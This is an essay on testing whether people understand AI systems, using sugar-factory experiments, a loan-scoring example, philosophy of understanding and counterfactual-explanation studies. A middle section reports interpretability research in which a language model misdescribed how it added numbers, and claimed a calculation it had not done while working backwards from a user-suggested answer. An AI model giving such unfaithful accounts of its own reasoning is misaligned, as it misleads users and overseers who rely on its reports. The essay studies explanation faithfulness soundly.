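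"Control" needs some qualification. The formula implies that a person typing numbers at random would hit the target on 11 to 14 per cent of trials, or about five in 40. In a later experiment with the same factory, Dienes and Fahey, in *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*, found that 20 volunteers averaged 8.2 successes in their first 40 trials and 13.0 in their next 40. They had clearly learned something, but they still missed the target on about two thirds of the later trials. It is less surprising that people cannot explain a skill they have only partly learned.

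### Whether the questions asked for what people had learned

Berry and Broadbent also found signs that people who were better at the task were worse at answering questions about it. Nine of the ten correlations between control and questionnaire scores were negative. Only one correlation differed significantly from zero on its own, but the average of all ten did too. Some psychologists took this as evidence of two modes of learning that interfere with each other, only one of which people can report.

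Berry later helped to develop a simpler explanation. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, point out that the factory has 12 possible outputs and 12 possible workforces, and so 144 combinations to discover. A typical question gave the present output as 6,000 tons and the next workforce as 900 and asked for the new output. (Leaving out the disturbance, it is 18 − 6 = 12, or 12,000 tons.) A good manager keeps output close to 9,000 tons much of the time and so sees few of the other combinations. A bad manager sees more of them, and may be able to answer more questions for that reason alone.

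Buchner and colleagues tested this with 38 students in Bonn, who managed the factory for two blocks of 30 trials and then answered 12 questions. In the second block, students who had met more combinations were on target less often (a correlation of −0.40) but answered more questions correctly (0.37). Only 79 of the 456 answers concerned a combination that the student had met. Students got 56 per cent of those right and 39 per cent of the rest.

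This explanation is incomplete. The correlation between control and answers was only −0.10 in the second block, too small to distinguish from zero. Buchner and colleagues found a strong negative correlation when they left out ten students who had done very well or very badly at both tasks, but they had used the same two scores to choose those students. They then ran a second experiment with 81 students, some of whom had a new target in each of three blocks of 20 trials. These students met more combinations than the others, whose target stayed the same (39.5 on average against 31.1), so they should have answered more of the 24 questions correctly, but they answered fewer (8.18 against 9.74). Seeing many combinations once or twice may teach less than seeing a few repeatedly.

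Buchner and colleagues give good reason to doubt that skill and reportable knowledge suppress each other. But their results don't justify using a written test to measure skill, because nobody could have used the questionnaire to pick out the better managers in either experiment. Their criticism also suggests that the bank's questions should match the officer's task. If her job is to find the change that reverses a refusal, a question about the score of an unusual applicant she would never meet will test something else.

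Another method avoids badly chosen questions by letting learners decide what to say. Stanley and colleagues (1989), whose study Dienes and Fahey describe, stopped people after every ten trials and asked for complete instructions on how to perform the task. Other people then tried to follow the instructions. When a learner suddenly improved at the task, her instructions did not improve at the same time. They helped other people only if she gave them at least four blocks, or 40 trials, after the improvement. In this study the skill came before the useful statement, the reverse of the order in Anderson's account. That order doesn't hold for every task, since Dienes and Fahey mention others in which people's instructions account for their performance immediately and completely.

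### Memory for single cases

If good managers were not using the formula, they may have been relying on memory of particular occasions. On this theory, a participant builds up something like a look-up table. If hiring 700 workers worked when the output was 5,000 tons, she hires 700 the next time she sees 5,000, and she doesn't need to know why it worked.

Dienes and Fahey tested this after training by showing their 20 volunteers each of the 12 possible outputs and asking what workforce would bring the factory to its target. The volunteers got no feedback, so they couldn't learn during the test. Their average score was 0.26 for outputs they had seen in training and 0.07 for outputs they had not. In earlier experiments, Dienes and Fahey had found that people did better than chance only in situations where they had already succeeded.

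The volunteers also said whether they remembered seeing each output. They were right 64 per cent of the time, but recognising an output did not make them any more likely to respond to it correctly. Dienes and Fahey infer that the memories guiding the responses were not conscious. With only 20 people, it is hard to tell whether recognition and correct responses were unrelated or only weakly related, and Dienes and Fahey compared the result with what conscious memory would have produced. Their conclusion fits Squire and Frambach's finding that amnesic patients could at first manage tasks of this kind as well as anyone else.

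Memory for single cases may not fully explain how well people perform. In the second experiment by Buchner and colleagues, students whose target kept changing went from 4.05 successes in the first block to 6.43 in the second, although moves that had worked for the old target would usually miss the new one. Some of what they had learned must have been more general than a list of winning moves, even if it was only a feeling for how strongly the factory reacts.

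Someone using the look-up table could pass a practical test as well as a written one. If she had memorised the best workforce for each of the 12 outputs, she would manage the factory as well as someone who knew the formula, as long as the target stayed at 9,000 tons. If the target changed to 3,000 tons, her table would no longer help, whereas someone who knew the formula could work out that an output of 5 now calls for a workforce of 4, because 8 − 5 = 3.

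The same goes for a loan officer who has learned from past refusals. If the bank tests her only on applications like those she has handled, it cannot tell whether she understands how the score responds to changes or just remembers what happened to similar applicants. The test would also have to include some applications of a kind she has not handled.

### Comprehension, enabledness and depth

Buschmeier and colleagues offer a model of understanding for explanations of AI that separates stating from doing. They call knowing that "comprehension" and knowing how "enabledness", and each can range from shallow to deep. Combining the two kinds of understanding with the two levels of depth gives four fields with gradual borders. Depth here means how well connected and flexible a person's understanding is. This is separate from the contrast between purpose and mechanism, since an officer can have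 a shallow or deep grasp of either.

Their main example is a short program that prints the song "99 Bottles". A counter starts at 99. While it is above zero, the program prints some lines about that number of bottles, subtracts one and prints the new number. Programmers call this a while-loop, and beginners often find it difficult.

| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Knowing that the program prints the song, and that it repeats the indented lines while the counter is above zero | Seeing that each round changes the counter and so affects the condition; noticing that the program will print "1 bottles"; seeing that a similar loop could retry a download until it is complete |
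| Enabledness | Making the song start at 77, or count down in twos | Getting rid of "1 bottles" by rearranging lines and combining loops |

One of the shallow tasks is harder than it looks. If a learner changes the program to count down in twos but leaves the start at 99, the counter eventually reaches 1. Because 1 is still above zero, the loop runs again, subtracts two and prints −1 bottles on the wall. The learner has made the requested change correctly, but the output is wrong. To prevent this, she needs to understand how the condition and the counter affect each other, which belongs under deep comprehension. The example supports the view of Buschmeier and colleagues that the two kinds of understanding support each other. It also suggests that a tester should run the learner's program to the end, not just check that she edited the right line.

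Buschmeier and colleagues give the example of a client who applies for a loan through a bank's website. She knows how to read counterfactual explanations but knows little about lending. The application form has fields for her income, her credit score and the size of the loan, among other things, which already gives her some idea of what the decision depends on. The system rejects her application. She then asks what would have happened with a different income, a smaller loan or a longer term, and learns that the factors interact, so small changes to several of them may affect the decision more than a large change to one. By experimenting further, she becomes able to predict the decision and work out which loans she could get. Buschmeier and colleagues say this gives her agency, by which they mean the ability to control and adapt her surroundings.

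The client in this thought experiment is unusually well prepared. Buschmeier and colleagues stress that she must already know how to interpret a counterfactual and how to ask a useful series of questions, and that with most current explanation methods she has to do all the work of reaching an understanding herself. A client without that preparation might read the same explanations and learn only one isolated fact about one refusal.

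Buschmeier and colleagues also make the stronger claim that nobody reaches deep enabledness without comprehension, and that this comprehension mostly has to be deep. If this were true, a tester would need only a demanding practical test, because anyone who passed it would also have the knowledge that a written test measures.

The sugar factory results are compatible with the claim, even though practice improved people's control without changing their answers. Deep enabledness, as Buschmeier and colleagues define it, includes adapting to new circumstances, and the volunteers in Dienes and Fahey's experiment did badly with outputs they had not met before, so their skill was shallow. The benefit of combining instruction with talking aloud even gives the claim a little support.

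Native speakers are more of a problem for this view. Buschmeier and colleagues cite people who grew up speaking English and always choose correctly between "I read" and "I am reading", but cannot explain the choice. These speakers form sentences they have never heard before, in circumstances nobody prepared them for, and it is hard to think of a more flexible skill. Another example is self-taught programmers who write correct loops but cannot justify them. Buschmeier and colleagues reply that such cases are rare among complex skills that people learn from explanations, and that very deep skill with hardly any comprehension does not occur in real life.

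The reply is reasonable if the claim covers only skills that begin with an explanation. As a general claim it is difficult to test, because Buschmeier and colleagues also hold that comprehension becomes observable only through abilities, which they count as signs of enabledness. These definitions tie comprehension so closely to enabledness that an experimenter would struggle to find a person who had one without the other. An officer who has learned the loan model from hundreds of cases, with no explanation, is more like the native speaker than the student of programming, so her bank should not assume that she can explain what she does.

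The opposite combination is also common. Psychologists use "inert knowledge" for what a person can state but does not use when it is relevant. Buschmeier and colleagues give the example of someone who knows all about spinning wheels, fibres and twist but has never learned how fast to draw out the wool. Berry and Broadbent's participants were in much the same position after instruction alone.

Buschmeier and colleagues count the skilled use of outside help, such as a web search, a colleague or a chatbot, as part of enabledness, so the tester must also decide whether to allow such help. A person with no programming skills may be able to run a script by putting ready-made commands in the right place, and even do it again in a slightly different setting, without understanding any more about programming than before. Whether that is enough depends on whether she will have the help when she needs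 it. A loan officer who always has a calculator for finding the smallest change doesn't need to do the sum in her head, but a test that lets her use the calculator won't show whether she would notice a wrong answer.

### Defining understanding by what a person can do

Some philosophers would say that a test of ability tests understanding itself. Alison Hills argues in *Understanding Why* (2016) that a person who understands why something is so has a set of intellectual abilities she calls cognitive control. The person can follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reasons, find the reasons for the conclusion, and do the same in similar cases with different details. Someone who has only accepted the right explanation from an expert may know why the thing is so without understanding why.

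Hills's list includes both saying and doing. An officer who tells a refused applicant the right amount but can't explain it would fail one part of the list, and an officer who recites the rule but can't apply it to a new applicant would fail another. On this view, the bank's two tests measure different parts of understanding, so the bank needs both.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez applies an ability account of understanding to machine learning and emphasizes success in using the system. He draws on philosophers of science who judge a person's understanding by her answers to what-if questions, including how to get a result she wants. One of them, Henk de Regt, gives the example of a student who can name the increase in carbon dioxide as the cause of global warming but does not understand the warming, because she has no model of the greenhouse effect. Páez also counts fixing, improving, profiting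 from and gaming a system as signs that a person understands it.

One attraction of this approach is that other people can see whether an officer's advice works, even though they can't inspect her mental model of the loan program directly. Páez quotes the philosopher Petri Ylikoski, who holds that we judge whether a person's internal model is correct by what she can do, and not the other way round. *Conceptualizing Understanding in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) recommends an ability account to researchers who design explanations, partly because an experimenter can turn an ability into a task. The difference between tasks matters with AI systems too. In an experiment Páez cites, rules helped people to identify the factor behind a system's advice but not to predict its advice in new situations.

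All these accounts have difficulty deciding which abilities to require. In the sugar factory, a manager with a good look-up table uses the system successfully, as Páez asks, at least while the target stays the same. But she cannot explain her choices, so she falls short of Hills's standard, and she cannot say what would happen after an output she has never seen. Páez accepts that there is no single benchmark and that the right one depends on the context and the user. That seems correct, but it means that "she understands the model" is an incomplete report. The bank has to say what the officer managed to do, and with which applicants.

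Páez also drops the requirement that a person's beliefs about the system be true. He thinks a simplified stand-in for a complicated model can produce understanding if it is "true enough" for the user's purposes, even though it is strictly false. Suppose an officer believes that the loan model looks only at income and debt, when it also counts missed payments. Her advice will be perfect as long as her customers have never missed a payment, because the term she leaves out is zero for all of them. The first applicant with a missed payment will get the wrong advice, and the bank could not have found the error by testing her on the earlier customers.

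## Checking that the explanation is true of the system

The officer who believed that the loan model ignores missed payments may have learned exactly what the bank taught her. Suppose her training leaflet gave the rule as 3I − 2D, with a pass mark of 5, because its writer forgot the last term, the one for missed payments. She learns the leaflet perfectly and gets full marks on ten practice applications, which her trainer wrote and marked using the same leaflet. One of the ten has an income of 40,000, debts of 20,000 and one missed payment. The leaflet's rule gives 12 − 4 = 8, so the officer and the trainer agree that the model will approve the loan, but the model computes 4 and refuses it.

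A test whose answers come from the explanation can only measure how well a person has learned the explanation, however hard the questions are. If the trainer had marked the answers against the model's real decisions, the officer would have got this one wrong, but nobody could have known from her mistake alone whether she or the leaflet was at fault. The bank might well have sent her back to study the same leaflet. It should therefore check the explanation before it tests anybody.

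An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the process that produced the system's output. Sounding reasonable is a poor guide to faithfulness, since 3I − 2D is a sensible way to score a loan even if the system doesn't use it. The problem is more pressing with language models, because a user can ask the model to explain its answer and will usually get fluent, sensible prose.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

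For example, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, as it added 36 and 59. It reports two paths working in parallel. One produced a rough total of about 92. The other computed only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

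The researchers then asked the model how it had reached 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the sum in that same conversation, they found the same two paths as before, so the model had not switched to carrying.

The researchers also intervened on the model by suppressing the activity that registers the final 6. The last-digit path failed, the rough total stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Nobody who adds by carrying could separate the two in this way, because the tens column depends on the carry. The particular wrong answers are harder to interpret. If the model answered 98 because it added 9 to 9 in the last column, the same reasoning would predict 92 when the researchers suppressed the final 9 instead, but the model answered 91.

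Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic directly. That would explain why it can add two numbers correctly but misstate how it did so. The sugar factory managers often could not say how they succeeded, whereas Claude gave a complete and correct method of addition, but not the one it used. Its answer correctly states the purpose of the calculation, which was to add two numbers, but describes only a mechanism that could have produced the result.

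A reader who believes the statement will still predict 95. She will correctly predict every sum that the model gets right, because all correct methods of addition give the same answer, so she would get full marks on a test that only asked her to predict those sums. She would do worse on a question about unfamiliar conditions, such as adding twenty-digit numbers. Carrying works the same way for two digits or twenty, so she would expect the model to use the same method. Someone who knew about the two paths would have no reason to expect this, because a rough total and a last digit don't determine most of the digits in between.

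This evidence is limited to simple sums in one model, which is now well behind the newest ones. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. The main tool is a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute network that researchers train to reproduce the original's internal activity with parts that are easier to interpret. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this tool on a toy network whose workings the researchers knew in advance. The network reached its answer through a sequence of steps, but the substitute could match its behaviour while replacing that sequence with separate single steps. Common training penalties encourage this, and there is preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

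An explanation of a model's inner workings can be unfaithful even if it predicts the model's behaviour. In the addition case, the researchers intervened on Claude as well as on the substitute. These interventions give good support for the claim that the rough total and the last digit come from separate paths, but less support for the finer details of either path.

Language models do sometimes describe what they do accurately. When asked for the square root of 0.64, the same model wrote out its working, and the trace showed it computing the square root of 64, as it claimed. But when asked for the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, and the researchers found no sign of it. If the user suggested an answer, the model worked backwards to find steps that would lead there.

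### Changing what the explanation names

The researchers confirmed that last finding without looking inside the model. They changed the answer that the user suggested, and the model's working changed to match. When they did the same with the square root, the model still computed the root of 64 as 8. In most tests of faithfulness, the tester likewise changes a factor, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

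Suppose the bank uses a language model to write its refusal letters. The applicant with a score of 4 receives a letter that blames her debts, her income and the fact that she has lived at her address for only a year. A tester takes her application, changes one fact at a time and runs the loan model again:

| Change | New score | Decision | In the letter? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt falls from 20,000 to 10,000 | 12 − 2 − 4 = 6 | Approve | Yes | Correctly named |
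| Income rises from 40,000 to 50,000 | 15 − 4 − 4 = 7 | Approve | Yes | Correctly named |
| Time at address rises from one year to ten | 12 − 4 − 4 = 4 | Refuse | Yes | Wrongly named |
| Missed payment removed | 12 − 4 = 8 | Approve | No | Wrongly left out |
| Different first name | 12 − 4 − 4 = 4 | Refuse | No | Correctly left out |

If the tester had changed only what the letter mentions, she would have caught the invented reason but not the missing one. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness (2026)* also compares a factor's influence on a language model's decision with its mention in the model's explanation, and proposes rewarding the model in training when the two agree. It also hypothesizes that the improvement will carry over to kinds of change not used in training. This matters because a model could otherwise learn to pass one test of faithfulness without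 becoming more faithful in general.

A factor can affect the score even if changing it leaves the decision the same. Another applicant with the same income and debts but three missed payments scores 12 − 4 − 12 = −4. Clearing her debts would raise the score to 0, and removing two of the missed payments would raise it to 4. Neither change alone would reverse the refusal, but both together would, by raising the score to 8. The tester should therefore look at the score, if the system provides one, or try changes in combination.

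This method also cannot check every kind of claim. It can show that the loan decision depends on debt, but it would not have shown that Claude's story about carrying was false. If the tester changes 36 to 37, the answer becomes 96, which is also what carrying would give. Checking a claim about the steps between input and output usually requires an intervention inside the system, which few people outside the company that built it can make.

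### How often models can change their own answers

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had language models propose the changes themselves. The study used two tasks: judging whether a film review was positive or negative, and judging the logical relation between two sentences. In the review task, a model gave its verdict, made the smallest edit it could that was meant to flip its own verdict, and then judged the edited review. The study measured faithfulness by the flip rate, the share of edits that changed the model's verdict.

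They tested ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, ranging from about one billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Larger models did much better. Size and flip rate had a correlation of 0.87, and the flip rate was about 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in size. Over the roughly six doublings from one billion to 70 billion parameters, that trend implies a difference of roughly 70 points.

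Kalyvas and colleagues also compared the edits with passages that human readers had marked as the evidence for a verdict. When a model was told to identify the key evidence before editing, its edits were smaller and fell more often within those passages, but they flipped the verdict less often. So the instruction made the explanations look more sensible to a person but made them less true of the model. A bank that chose an explanation method by asking its staff which was more convincing could easily pick the worse one.

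The flip rate is an imperfect measure of self-knowledge. Anyone who writes well can turn a hostile review into a friendly one by replacing "dreadful" with "wonderful", and most classifiers would change their verdict. The larger models may just have been better at editing. A successful edit shows that the changed words were enough to alter the verdict, but not that the model found them by using information about its own decision process. The models are also old, and the study covers only choices between two labels.

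### Whether understanding requires truth

When a tester finds something false in an explanation, the bank has to decide whether to withdraw it. Most useful explanations are simplified, and philosophers disagree about how much falsehood an explanation can contain and still produce understanding.

Carl Hempel held the traditional view that a scientific explanation must be true, a condition philosophers call factivity. Without this condition, Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the planets circle the earth, would count as an explanation of what we see in the sky. If understanding depends on explanation, as Michael Strevens and Kareem Khalifa have argued, then someone with only a false account does not understand.

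In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), Páez argues that explanations of opaque AI models cannot meet this standard. He says that even someone who examined every weight in a deep neural network could not trace a particular decision to a causal path through it. He adds that developers introduce randomness when they select data and train the network. He proposes aiming for understanding instead of explanation in the strict sense, because understanding can tolerate some falsehood. Moderate factivists require only the central claims to be true. Catherine Elgin goes further, arguing that science depends on "felicitous falsehoods", such as models and idealisations, which help people grasp facts they could not reach otherwise. Páez extends her idea to the stand-ins that he regards as "true enough".

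Páez's claim that true explanations are out of reach now looks too strong. Randomness in training affects which weights a network ends up with, but researchers can still study what those weights do with a given input. Work on Claude's addition and on the curve detector in InceptionV1 has produced partial explanations that held up when researchers intervened on the networks. Páez also notes that relaxing the truth requirement is more controversial for understanding why something happened than for understanding a whole subject or system, and the refused applicant is asking why something happened.

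Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends simple stand-ins for the network, such as LIME's approximations, against what he calls the rationalization objection. Critics say that a stand-in computes its results in a completely different way from the network and sometimes gives a different result. They conclude that it provides a rationalisation of the decision, like a respectable motive that a person invents after the fact. Fleisher replies that idealised scientific models also misrepresent their subjects and still provide understanding. Physicists, for instance, often treat gas molecules as points that take up no space, and learn a lot about how pressure changes with temperature.

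This reply is partly convincing. LIME's simple model identifies the features that mattered most to a decision, and a claim about what mattered can be true even if the network computes its results quite differently. Claude's story about carrying, however, is a claim about the steps themselves, so it is true only if the network follows those steps. An explanation has to be true in what it asserts, but the method that produced it need not resemble the original system.

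The objection about different results is harder to answer. A physicist knows which of her assumptions are false and roughly when they start to matter, for example when the gas is so dense that the molecules fill much of the space. A loan officer with a simplified explanation usually doesn't know this. Suppose the bank's new network counts income only up to 100,000, and someone builds a stand-in from applicants who earn between 30,000 and 60,000. The stand-in may correctly show that each extra 10,000 adds three points for those applicants. An officer who repeats this to a customer earning 150,000 will be wrong, and she can't tell that from the explanation. Somebody has to compare the stand-in with the network to learn where it stops working, which still means checking whether the explanation is true.

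Some critics would avoid the problem by using models simple enough to understand directly. Fleisher reports Cynthia Rudin's argument that for many purposes such models are about as accurate as opaque ones, and that developers should then use them. The bank's three-term rule, for example, needs no stand-in because people can understand the rule itself. Many developers reply that opaque networks are considerably more accurate at tasks such as recognising images and translating, so her advice does not cover every case.

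In *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023) question whether explanations should aim to be faithful and complete. They suggest that for some uses it may be enough to tell people about a model's limitations or let them experiment with it. But they also warn that explanations can hinder learning by exposing people to misleading regularities, and that simplified explanations may make people feel they understand when they don't.

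The two camps are closer than they seem, since hardly anyone demands that every detail of an explanation be true. Fleisher cites work by Strevens and Khalifa, among others, as accepting that idealised models can produce understanding. The camps still disagree about which details may be false. For the bank, that depends on what its staff and customers will do with the explanation.

### Which falsehoods are harmless

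A falsehood in an explanation is harmless if the reader would reach the same conclusions without it in all the cases she is likely to meet. To apply this rule, the bank needs to list the inferences she will draw, work out each one from the explanation and then from the system, and compare the results.

Claude's story about carrying is harmless to someone who only wants to know the sum of 36 and 59. It could mislead a teacher who wants to know whether the model's mistakes will resemble her pupils'. The letter that gives a short time at an address as the reason is worse, because the applicant may wait years to fix something that never counted against her.

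The size of an error is a poor guide to its harm. The applicant with a score of 4 needs a little over 3,333 of extra income, which an officer might wrongly round to 3,500 or 3,000. With 3,500 more, she would score 13.05 − 4 − 4 = 5.05 and get the loan, but with only 3,000 more, she would score 12.9 − 4 − 4 = 4.9 and the model would refuse her again.

The auditor is the hardest reader to write for, because the bank can't list in advance everything she will infer from the explanation. The bank should give her the rule or, if the model is too complicated for that, tell her what the explanation leaves out and which applicants it has been checked on.

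## Testing what people can say about an AI system and do with it

Suppose the bank corrects its leaflet to give the whole rule and retrains its loan officers. Because the leaflet is now accurate, a wrong answer is evidence about the officer or about how well the leaflet teaches. The trainer can ask officers to describe the model or give them a task that requires using it.

### Asking people to describe the system

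Factual questions, such as how many points a missed payment costs, are the easiest to set and mark, as long as the answers come from the model and not the leaflet. An officer who says "four" can recall the fact when asked, but she may not think of it when she is with an applicant. It's also possible for an officer to have a good sense of how missed payments affect the model's output without being able to give the number, just as people can manage the sugar factory fairly well without being able to describe it.

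The trainer learns more if she asks the officer to explain the model as if to a new colleague, because the question no longer gives away part of the answer, but the answers are harder to mark. Before reading any of them, she should list what a full answer includes: that income raises the score, that debts and missed payments lower it, and what the three weights and the pass mark are. A second person should mark the same answers without knowing who has read the leaflet, since a marker who hopes the leaflet worked may mark vague answers generously.

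Graders should also deduct marks for false claims. An officer who writes that the model considers income, debts, missed payments, age and time at an address has named all three real factors, but she has also named two false ones and would give applicants bad advice. The same applies when people pick the factors that matter from a list, a common test in research because a computer can mark it. Without a penalty, anyone could get full marks by ticking every factor.

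An officer who explains the system well may only be reciting the leaflet. To check, the trainer can ask a question whose answer follows from the leaflet but isn't in it. For example, the trainer could ask whether another 20,000 of debt or another missed payment would lower an applicant's score more. Both would lower it by four points, because the score falls by two points for every 10,000 of debt and by four for each missed payment. An officer who has memorised these weights without thinking about them may choose the missed payment, because four is more than two. If she answers several such questions correctly, she is probably not reciting. If she gets them wrong, she may have made an arithmetic slip, so the trainer should look at her working before concluding that she has learned only the words.

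### An early comparison of two formats

Lamberti and Wallace (1990), in *Intelligent Interface Design*, studied employees who solved diagnostic problems with an expert system, a program that reasons with knowledge collected from specialists. The program presented its knowledge in either a procedural or a declarative format, presumably as steps to follow or as facts about the problem. Some questions required concrete knowledge and others abstract knowledge. Lamberti and Wallace measured how quickly and accurately the employees worked.

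Skilled employees were faster and more accurate overall, but the program improved the performance of less skilled employees more. Less skilled employees were faster on the concrete questions, while skilled employees did better on the abstract ones. Lamberti and Wallace concluded that people with different levels of skill need different formats, and that the uncertainty of the task also matters. *Intelligent-systems design*, a thesis about an expert system for computer diagnostics at a multinational manufacturer, also found that the program saved more time for less skilled users than for skilled ones.

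These results don't show that a procedural format produces procedural knowledge. "Procedural" and "declarative" described what the program presented, and the employees had the program to help them as they worked. Someone can follow good instructions quickly and remember none of them the next day. A person may also answer quickly either because she understands the problem or because she has stopped checking the program's advice. But the study gives a good reason to report results for beginners and experienced staff separately, since a bank that averaged the two could miss that an explanation helped only its new officers.

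### Four tasks for a loan officer

In forward simulation, one test of procedural knowledge, a person predicts the system's output for a given input. In other tests, she predicts how a change to the input will affect the output, finds an input that produces an output she wants, or decides when to rely on the system. The table gives an example of each test with the loan model, and other reasons an officer might pass or fail.

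| Test | Example | Other reasons for a pass | Other reasons for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Will the model approve this applicant? | Most applicants get the same decision, so she always gives that answer | She makes a mistake in the sum |
| Effect of a changed input | What happens if this applicant repays 10,000? | Common sense tells her that less debt is better | She knows the direction of the effect but not its size |
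| Obtaining a wanted output | What could this refused applicant do to get the loan? | She suggests a change so large that it would work for anyone | She rules out a change that she wrongly thinks the applicant can't make |
| Deciding when to rely | Should the bank accept this decision or check it? | She knows a lot about lending and ignores the model | She understands the model but not what makes a borrower risky |

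A careful trainer can remove some of these other reasons. For example, if she asks for the smallest sufficient change, an officer can no longer pass by telling every applicant to earn another 100,000. To test reliance, she needs cases where the model is wrong as well as cases where it is right, because an officer who doesn't understand the model can still catch every mistake by rejecting everything, or keep every correct decision by accepting everything.

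An officer can pass one of these tests and fail another. If she knows only that debt counts against applicants, she can correctly say that repaying 10,000 will help, but not whether it will help enough, which is what the applicant wants to know.

### Measuring what the explanation added

A high score on any of these tests doesn't show that the explanation was responsible for it. The trainer needs to know how well people would have done without the explanation, and the usual measure is a difference:

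gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose 40 new officers have never seen the loan model. The bank picks 20 of them at random to read the leaflet, and then all 40 predict the model's decisions on the same 20 new applications. The officers with the leaflet get 17 right on average, or 85 per cent. The others average 14, or 70 per cent. The gain is 15 percentage points.

If the model refused 13 of the 20 applicants, an officer could get 65 per cent by predicting a refusal every time, and common sense about lending would probably raise that a little. Without the second group, the bank might have missed this and credited the leaflet with the whole 85 per cent. The bank chose the groups at random because officers who volunteer to read a leaflet may already be better at the task. It could save money by testing the same 20 officers before and after they read the leaflet,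 but some of the improvement might then come from practice. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a long review of the field, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) urge researchers to describe their control conditions as fully as experimental psychologists do.

The applications must be new for a similar reason. If the leaflet explains one applicant's refusal and the test includes the same applicant, an officer only has to remember the answer. Even new applications can be too easy. Almost anyone would expect the model to approve a rich applicant with no debts, so on a test full of such applicants both groups would score near 100 per cent and the gain would be near zero, however good the leaflet was.

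Better test cases separate people who know the rule from people who are making a plausible guess. An applicant with an income of 20,000, no debts and no missed payments scores 6, and the model approves the loan. An applicant with an income of 60,000, debts of 50,000 and one missed payment scores 18 − 10 − 4 = 4, and the model refuses the loan. An officer who predicted the model's decisions from income alone would get both wrong.

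Since the gain depends on how much room there is for improvement, some researchers adjust for this. In the example, officers without the leaflet got 30 per cent of the predictions wrong, and the leaflet removed half of those errors (0.15 ÷ 0.30 = 0.5). The same gain of 15 points would have removed three quarters of the errors if officers without the leaflet had got 80 per cent of the predictions right, but only a quarter if they had got 40 per cent right.

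The gain can also be negative. The old leaflet would have led officers to predict approval for the applicant whose missed payment lowers her score to 4. An officer without a leaflet might have thought the missed payment looked bad and correctly predicted refusal.

A positive gain shows that the explanation helped these people predict the system's output in cases like these. A gain near zero is harder to interpret. The explanation may have been useless, but the test may also have been too easy or too hard, people may have skipped the explanation, or too few people may have taken part to reveal a real difference.

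### Feeding aliens and naming plants

Few experiments record both what people do with an AI system and what they can say about it. In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer asked players to look after a pack of imaginary creatures called shubs. In each of 12 rounds, a player chose up to six leaves of each of five plants, and a model used this choice to calculate how many shubs the pack gained or lost. The pack started at 20 and could not fall below two. After every second round, players saw a summary of their last two choices. One group also saw counterfactual explanations, each describing a similar meal that would have produced a better result. Nobody has experience of feeding shubs, so differences in prior knowledge could not affect the scores.

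The size of the pack measured how well players could get the output they wanted. Afterwards, players answered two questions, one about which plants mattered and one about which did not. For each question, Kuhl and colleagues counted how many of the five plants the player classified correctly. Random answers would average 2.5.

In the first experiment, the pack of shubs grew with each leaf of plant 2, up to five leaves, but only if the meal also included one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. All 19 players without explanations ended with the minimum of two shubs. The 20 players with explanations did much better at feeding. They also scored higher on naming the plants that mattered (3.00 against 1.90) and those that did not (3.21 against 2.42), so the feeding and naming results agreed.

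The second experiment had 43 players and a simpler rule, in which plant 5 no longer mattered. Players with explanations again did better at feeding and were clearly ahead from the fifth round on. But they were hardly any better at naming the plants that mattered (3.18 against 3.00), and both groups scored about 2.8 for the plants that did not matter.

The scoring hid at least one difference between the groups. All the players with explanations recognised that plant 2 mattered, but only 57 per cent of the others did. A player who named only plant 2 and a player who named only plant 4 would both get four out of five, although plant 2 is the one that makes the pack grow. Kuhl and colleagues acknowledge that their score may not have been sensitive enough. A trainer who asks officers to list the factors in a loan decision could make the same mistake by giving equal marks for a factor that decides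 most cases and one that rarely matters.

Two other experiments with the game compared different kinds of counterfactual. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) showed one group the closest meal that would have worked better, and limited the other group's explanations to meals found in the model's training data. The group shown the closest meals had larger packs by the last two rounds, although the researchers had expected meals from the training data to help more because they were more typical. The group with larger packs was no better at naming the plants that mattered, and its score was not reliably above chance.

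In *For Better or Worse* (2023), Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer divided players into four groups. One group saw explanations of how a meal could have been better, one saw how it could have been worse, one saw both, and one saw neither. Players who learned how to do better had the largest packs. Those who learned only how they could have done worse did no better than players without explanations.

| What the experiment compared | Players | Better at feeding | Score for naming plants |
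|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals or none, three plants matter | 39 | Counterfactuals | 3.00 against 1.90 out of 5 |
| Counterfactuals or none, two plants matter | 43 | Counterfactuals | 3.18 against 3.00 out of 5 |
| Closest or typical meals | 74 | Closest meals | 2.85 against 3.21 out of 5 |
| Better meals, worse meals, both or neither | 158 | Better meals | 6.62, 5.24, 6.00 and 6.70 out of 10 |

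The scores in the first three rows are for naming the plants that mattered, while those in the last row combine both questions. In the last experiment, players who saw better meals beat those who saw worse meals on both measures. But the highest score for naming plants came from the players without explanations, who had done poorly at feeding. A likely reason, according to Kuhl and colleagues, is that many players in that group answered "I do not know" and the analysis left those answers out. The average therefore covered mainly the people who had worked something out or were confident that they had. A trainer should include "I don't know" answers and give them no marks. If she leaves them out, a leaflet that encourages hesitant officers to answer could appear to make the group less knowledgeable.

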